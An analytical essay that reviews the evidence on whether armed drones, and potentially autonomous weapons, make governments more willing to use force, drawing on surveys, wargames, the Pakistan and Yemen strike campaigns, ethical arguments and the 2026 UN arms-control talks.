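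Readers preferred drones to ground troops whatever the aim. They also preferred drones to crewed aircraft, except for stopping mass killings. That exception counts against Beauchamp and Savulescu's hope that drones would make humanitarian interventions easier to launch. But the differences were small. Replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as support differed between men and women, and Walsh and Schulzke concluded that the change would matter mainly when the public was closely divided. Fighting terrorists was the most popular aim with any weapon, so public opinion may not have been much of an obstacle to the campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen even without drones. Walsh and Schulzke's later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), describes the effects of drones on public support as "important but nuanced".

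The experiment may not isolate the effect of the weapon. Governments may choose drones for places where soldiers would be in special danger, and readers may know this. Someone who reads about a drone strike could then imagine a different conflict from someone who reads about a ground attack, so a difference in their answers could come from the conflict rather than the weapon.

*The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh 2020) reports three new experiments in which readers learned that weather conditions had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops, so they could not infer anything about the mission from the choice of weapon. Support no longer differed between the two. This suggests that much, and perhaps all, of the effect in the original study, which Walsh co-wrote, came from what readers assumed about the conflict.

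Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022. Respondents read a story in which al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had tried to bomb an airliner from their own country, and their government planned to attack the group's bases. They rated the plan from 1 (definitely should not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should), and also rated how likely the attack was to kill any of their country's military personnel.

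| Planned attack | Support (1–7) | Perceived likelihood of own side's deaths (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with a reminder that no personnel would be at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

Drones were more popular than paratroopers, but only by 0.11 standard deviations. If you picked one reader of each story at random, the drone reader would be more supportive about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The Polish sample and one of the two Italian samples account for most of the effect, and Germany showed no clear difference. The study kept the original design, without the weather, so it has the same weakness.

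Readers understood that drones were much safer for their own side, and the reminder strengthened that belief, but their support barely changed (last column of the table). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of casualties on its own side holds the public back. Information about the victims had a larger effect. Support fell by 0.27 standard deviations when the story added that drone strikes had often killed civilians, and by 0.23 when it said that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists. The US government kept both facts from its own public for years.

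These experiments cannot settle what happened in a covert campaign. They measure how people react to an attack that a government has announced, and the CIA did not announce its strikes. Their scenarios also begin after officials have chosen a target and made a plan. If drones matter because they lead officials to consider attacks that would otherwise never have reached the president, a survey about a finished plan will miss that effect.

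### What officers do when they lose an aircraft

Wargames can study people who more closely resemble those who decide whether to use force. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to respond to a crisis in which Katunia, an invented country, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died.

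All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike in return, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats and shows of force. Some players made jokes, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend a strike anyway, random assignment would have put those three in the crewed group only one time in 35.

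The crewed teams were also reacting to four deaths, which alone could explain the result. Lin-Greenberg therefore gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers and varied what happened to the pilot. On average, the officers chose a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot had been captured or rescued.

Real events fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

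Lin-Greenberg bases his prediction of more but milder conflicts partly on this muted reaction to losing a drone. He also expects less escalation because drones collect intelligence that can prevent a larger clash, and because a drone attack is less of an insult to the country it hits. According to MIT News, he describes these trends as "probabilistic rather than deterministic", so a drone strike on the wrong target could still start a war.

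The wargames support the prediction that conflicts will be milder, but not that they will be more frequent. They begin with an aircraft already in the air and test how its owner responds to losing it, so they can't show whether the owner would have sent a crewed aircraft in the first place. For the claim that drones make force more common, Lin-Greenberg relies on other evidence, including case studies of American and Israeli operations. He also acknowledges that a wargame can show that a decision is plausible but can't predict what leaders will do in a real crisis, and that elected officials may weigh things differently from officers.

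It is also a stretch to apply Lin-Greenberg's findings about Katunia to AQAP. The wargames involve a dispute between two states that each fear a war with the other, and AQAP could not threaten the United States with that kind of war. Players in the wargames showed restraint by not starting to bomb, but the United States was already trying to kill AQAP's members, so it no longer had that option. In Yemen, escalation was more likely to mean that the United States widened its own campaign or got drawn into someone else's war. In 2020, for example, it struck members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards there, which Sterman cites as a sign that the fight against al-Qaeda could become entangled with other conflicts.

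### Do drones make wars longer?

In *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) are much less optimistic than Lin-Greenberg. They argue that cheap drones encourage rebels to take up arms by giving them a kind of air force, and let foreign governments join in without risking their own people. They also argue that drones prolong the fighting because they can spot and attack advancing troops, which makes it hard for either side to win.

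Between 2018 and 2023, the number of states using drones reportedly rose from 16 to 40, and the number of armed groups that had carried out a drone attack from six to 91. Iran and Egypt have supplied drones to Sudan's army, while the United Arab Emirates has supplied them to the army's opponents. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwandan drone strikes helped the M23 rebels capture Goma. The rebels now hold the city with far more outside support than they had in their failed revolt of 2012 and 2013.

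These examples show how drones could prolong a war, but not how often they do. Schwartz and colleagues mostly discuss wars in which drones played a large part, without comparing them to a matching set of wars fought without drones. They also name exceptions. Azerbaijan used drones to defeat Armenia quickly, and a government with good surveillance may stop a rebellion before it starts. Much of their argument concerns cheap drones used by rebels, which has little to do with the United States flying Reapers over people who can't reach them.

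Schwartz and colleagues' point about foreign intervention does apply to Yemen. The United States kept striking AQAP after the civil war broke out in 2014, though it would have been far more reluctant to send troops there. This is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's finding, because he studies whether one incident leads to a bigger one, while Schwartz and colleagues study how long a war lasts. A government can respond mildly every time it loses a drone and still be carrying out strikes in the same country fifteen years later.

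## Does the argument carry over to autonomous weapons?

The argument about drones carries over to autonomous weapons fairly well, but most of the evidence from Pakistan and Yemen does not. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Like a drone, it can keep its owner's forces out of danger, but a drone has a crew that decides when to fire.

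Governments disagree about where to draw that line. The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a summary of states' views, records that they have no agreed definition of these weapons. Several states would exempt certain automatic missile defences, which armed forces have used for decades. Several also think a person doesn't count as a human decision-maker if their input makes no real difference to the choice of target. On that view, a drone whose crew merely approved whatever a computer proposed would be close to autonomous.

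### Wars that the public does not want

Two academics made the argument about robots in 2008, when the surge of strikes in Pakistan was only beginning. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *How Just Could a Robot War Be?*, pointed out that leaders of democracies have to persuade their citizens to support a war, and that the expected number of dead soldiers is central to that effort. He feared that robots would "make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war". The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, in *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, described the number of body bags coming home as one of the greatest inhibitors of military action.

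Both rely on a premise of the drone argument, that the prospect of losses deters leaders from using force. The survey experiments on drones are some evidence against this, because support for an attack barely changed when respondents learned that their own side's personnel would be safe. But those surveys described limited attacks in Yemen, whereas Asaro had in mind whole wars in which thousands of soldiers might die. Fear of casualties could matter much more in such wars.

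In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), the AI researchers Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would let a strong state fight a war of aggression against a weak one with less trouble at home. They also expect well-matched states to have more small clashes, any of which could escalate. They recommend keeping human soldiers on the battlefield.

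This recommendation makes sense if danger to soldiers is what restrains leaders, but it is harsh. A government that followed it would accept deaths it could prevent, and a soldier sent to fight in a justified war would have good reason to complain. The recommendation would also do least to restrain rulers who don't answer to voters. The same reasoning would apply to drones, which governments show no sign of giving up.

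### Roff's case and Phillips's reply

In 2015, the scholar Heather Roff made the bolder claim that even a state defending itself against an invasion would violate ad bellum proportionality if it planned to fight with autonomous weapons. Phillips (2021) sets out and rejects this argument in *The Automation of Authority*.

Roff starts from the philosopher Thomas Hurka's version of the rule, in which only benefits connected to the just cause count in favour of a war, but every kind of harm counts against it. For example, a state can't justify a war by its benefits to the economy, but damage to the economy is a reason not to fight.

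Roff then considers a country whose first line of defence is machines. An invader at first destroys only property, and damage to property does not justify killing people. Phillips answers that the invader is threatening the country's territory, whatever it destroys first. This reply seems right, and Roff anticipated it.

Roff's main argument concerns what happens after the opening exchange. Roff thinks autonomous weapons would embitter the other side, making peace harder to reach. Roff also expects them to start an arms race, and autonomous wars to become more common as they become easier to fight. As evidence of this bitterness, Roff cites American drones in Iraq, Pakistan and Yemen, which Roff says bred animosity and helped terrorist groups recruit.

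Phillips responds that any lopsided war causes resentment, and that wars between governments and armed groups are already so unequal that autonomous weapons might add little more. Phillips also argues that a state with a just cause need not give so much weight to its opponent's opinion.

Events in Yemen support Phillips on the first point. In 2010 an American cruise missile killed the deputy governor of Marib, and the killing turned his tribe against the government. There is no sign that people would have been less angry if a pilot had done it. But the case also counts against Phillips's last point, because the deputy governor's tribe was not the enemy. Strikes can anger bystanders and allies, whose goodwill a state needs if it wants the fighting to end.

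Phillips blames leaders rather than weapons for how often states go to war. A state that respects the principle of last resort won't fight more often just because fighting is easier, and an impartial machine might even identify peaceful options that people miss. Phillips also expects the states that can build autonomous weapons to be large, stable democracies, where "abundant oversight" would keep abuses to a minimum.

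The drone campaigns give little reason for this confidence. The United States is a large, stable democracy, yet its officials stretched the meaning of "imminent" and kept their estimate of civilian deaths secret for years. Democracies are also not the only developers. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists Russia among the leading countries developing AI weapons.

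### Can the rules of war settle the question?

Some critics of Asaro and Roff think their whole approach misuses *jus ad bellum*. Proportionality is a judgement about a particular war, and even that involves a lot of guesswork. Judging a weapon by the same rule would mean adding up the harm from wars that nobody has planned yet, each of which would affect the length and brutality of the next. Nobody knows how to do that calculation. The weapon's accuracy doesn't help settle the question either, because a state can fight a disproportionate war with very precise weapons.

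These critics are right that nobody can calculate a total. But a government can judge that a weapon is likely to make war more common without forecasting every war, much as it can judge that selling arms to a region is dangerous. If the effect of autonomous weapons on future wars is unknowable, their supporters also can't promise that the weapons will save lives overall.

Critics reply that the rule of last resort binds leaders however tempting a weapon may be, so a leader who skips diplomacy because machines have made war easier is at fault for breaking it. This is true, but it does not answer Asaro, who was predicting what leaders would do. Leaders may break a rule that binds them, so there is still reason to guard against the temptation.

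The critics accept that the feared wars might happen, but they argue that *jus ad bellum* is the wrong tool for judging whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. Even if they are right, it still matters for arms control whether the weapons would make war more common, and finding out requires evidence about how leaders behave.

Other philosophers argue the opposite, that autonomous weapons could offer an alternative to war. A state that could use them to destroy a single missile site might not need to invade. As with drones, such a strike reduces the use of force only if the state would otherwise have invaded.

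The case is stronger when the weapons are defensive. If cheap autonomous weapons let a small country inflict heavy losses on an invader, they would raise the political threshold for attacking it. The drone campaigns provide no evidence about this possibility, because the people under attack had no comparable defence.

### What autonomy adds to remote control

Another objection is that autonomy can add little because drones already keep the attacker's forces out of danger. This is nearly true of a campaign like the one in Pakistan, where the CIA sent no pilots and so lost none. But autonomous weapons and remotely piloted drones differ in other ways.

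| | Drones in Pakistan and Yemen | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| People needed | A crew for each aircraft in use | Possibly a few people for many weapons |
| Time to decide | Crews could watch a target for hours or days | Possibly seconds |
| Radio link | Needed to aim and fire | Not needed after activation |
| Who decides to fire | The crew and its commanders | The weapon, within limits people set |

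Autonomous aircraft could need fewer people than remotely piloted drones. In an invented example, keeping one drone over a valley around the clock takes three shifts of three people, so a hundred drones would need 900. If nine people could supervise a hundred autonomous aircraft, the number needed would fall by 99%.

How much that matters depends on what limits the number of strikes. Even in the peak year of 2010, the CIA struck Pakistan only about once every three days, and a shortage of crews is unlikely to have been the main reason it didn't strike more. It also had to find targets, and computers already help with that. According to a figure Phillips cites, US forces collected biometric data from 1.1 million people in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2011, equal to about one in six men of fighting age. But Phillips notes that analysing data is different from deciding whom to kill. A weapon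 that did both could carry out signature strikes without anyone checking whether the pattern of behaviour pointed to a militant.

Radio links are probably more important. A capable army can jam the signal between a drone and its crew, which makes drones less useful against the opponents who are most dangerous to pilots. An autonomous weapon can keep operating without the signal, so an attacker could use force at low risk in wars where it would otherwise have to risk its own people or stay out.

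The same may be true on the ground. Drones can kill a man in a house, but they can't search the house or hold a town. If autonomous machines could take over some of that work, they would spare soldiers in the operations that drones have not made safe. Asaro's argument has the most force here, since these are the operations in which soldiers die.

Speed creates a different problem. Phillips imagines a government that deploys autonomous weapons in peacetime, without human supervision, to deal with groups that might attack. The weapons could then begin hostilities themselves. *Jus ad bellum* requires a legitimate authority to make that decision, and Phillips doubts that a machine can be one. This problem did not arise with drones in Pakistan or Yemen because people ordered the strikes, however secret they were. An autonomous weapon could start a fight that no leader had chosen, even if leaders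 were as reluctant as ever to go to war.

### Force between states

The campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen are a poor guide to war between states. The United States was attacking armed groups that could not reach its aircraft, often with the consent of the Pakistani or Yemeni government.

A state under attack can hit back at the attacker's cities, ships and trade, even if the attacker sends only machines. Removing the danger to soldiers therefore takes away a smaller part of what deters a leader than it would if the target were too weak to retaliate. Leaders should be most tempted to attack these weak targets, which is the kind of war of aggression that Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear.

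In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, which are closer to this kind of conflict, military teams responded more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. The finding may well hold for autonomous weapons, since they have no crew to lose either. But the teams had time to discuss how to respond. If both sides had weapons that returned fire within seconds, the fighting might spread before anyone could discuss it.

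A government hit by an autonomous weapon also might not know whether anyone had ordered the strike. Being able to blame a malfunction could give both sides a way to back down, but it could also tempt a government to order attacks it planned to disown. The drone campaigns can't show which effect is more likely, because human crews fired every missile.

There is little battlefield experience with autonomous weapons so far. According to ABC News, activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed aircraft able to strike targets independently had been used in a few cases in conflict zones, but not widely. Even if these reports are correct, they concern wars that were already under way. They show that soldiers will use such weapons, but not that having them makes a government more willing to go to war.

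Public debate often conflates remotely piloted drones with autonomous weapons. Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* reports a June 2026 speech in which Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that the long-feared reality of autonomous weapons "is now upon us". Türk then spoke of drone attacks in Ukraine and of more than 1,000 civilians killed by drone strikes in Sudan between January and May. That total covers drone strikes in general, so it can't be used to work out how many people autonomous weapons have killed.

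### The threshold at the United Nations

The idea of a lowered threshold has become standard language at the UN. The General Assembly's 2023 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, adopted by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, expresses concern about "lowering the threshold for conflict", the risk of an arms race and the spread of such weapons to armed groups. In 2024 the Assembly added miscalculation and escalation to the list of dangers.

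The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, keeps the longer list. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 text mentions drones, Pakistan or Yemen. Both put the threshold in the preamble, as one "possible" consequence among several, and offer no evidence for it. The votes show that most governments are willing to name the danger, but they are not evidence of how likely it is.

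Governments have had more trouble agreeing on what to do. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. The treaty has 128 member states, any of which can block a decision.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Elmer Schialer of Peru, the chair of one of its committees, proposed negotiating a draft protocol to be ready by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had just voted in a General Assembly committee for the convention to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine abstained.

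The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran into the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the conference's mandate shrank. Løvold favours a treaty, but the account is detailed. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about 2 a.m., states were still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

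The states therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years without deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The campaigners' description seems more accurate, since the United States and Russia can each still veto the result.

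Even a strong treaty might do little about the threshold. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni, as saying that the process should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. That law governs how states fight, not whether they use force. Requiring a person to approve each attack would help indirectly, because the need for human operators would limit how many attacks a state could carry out at once. But the CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan would have met that requirement, and it still included more than 400 strikes.
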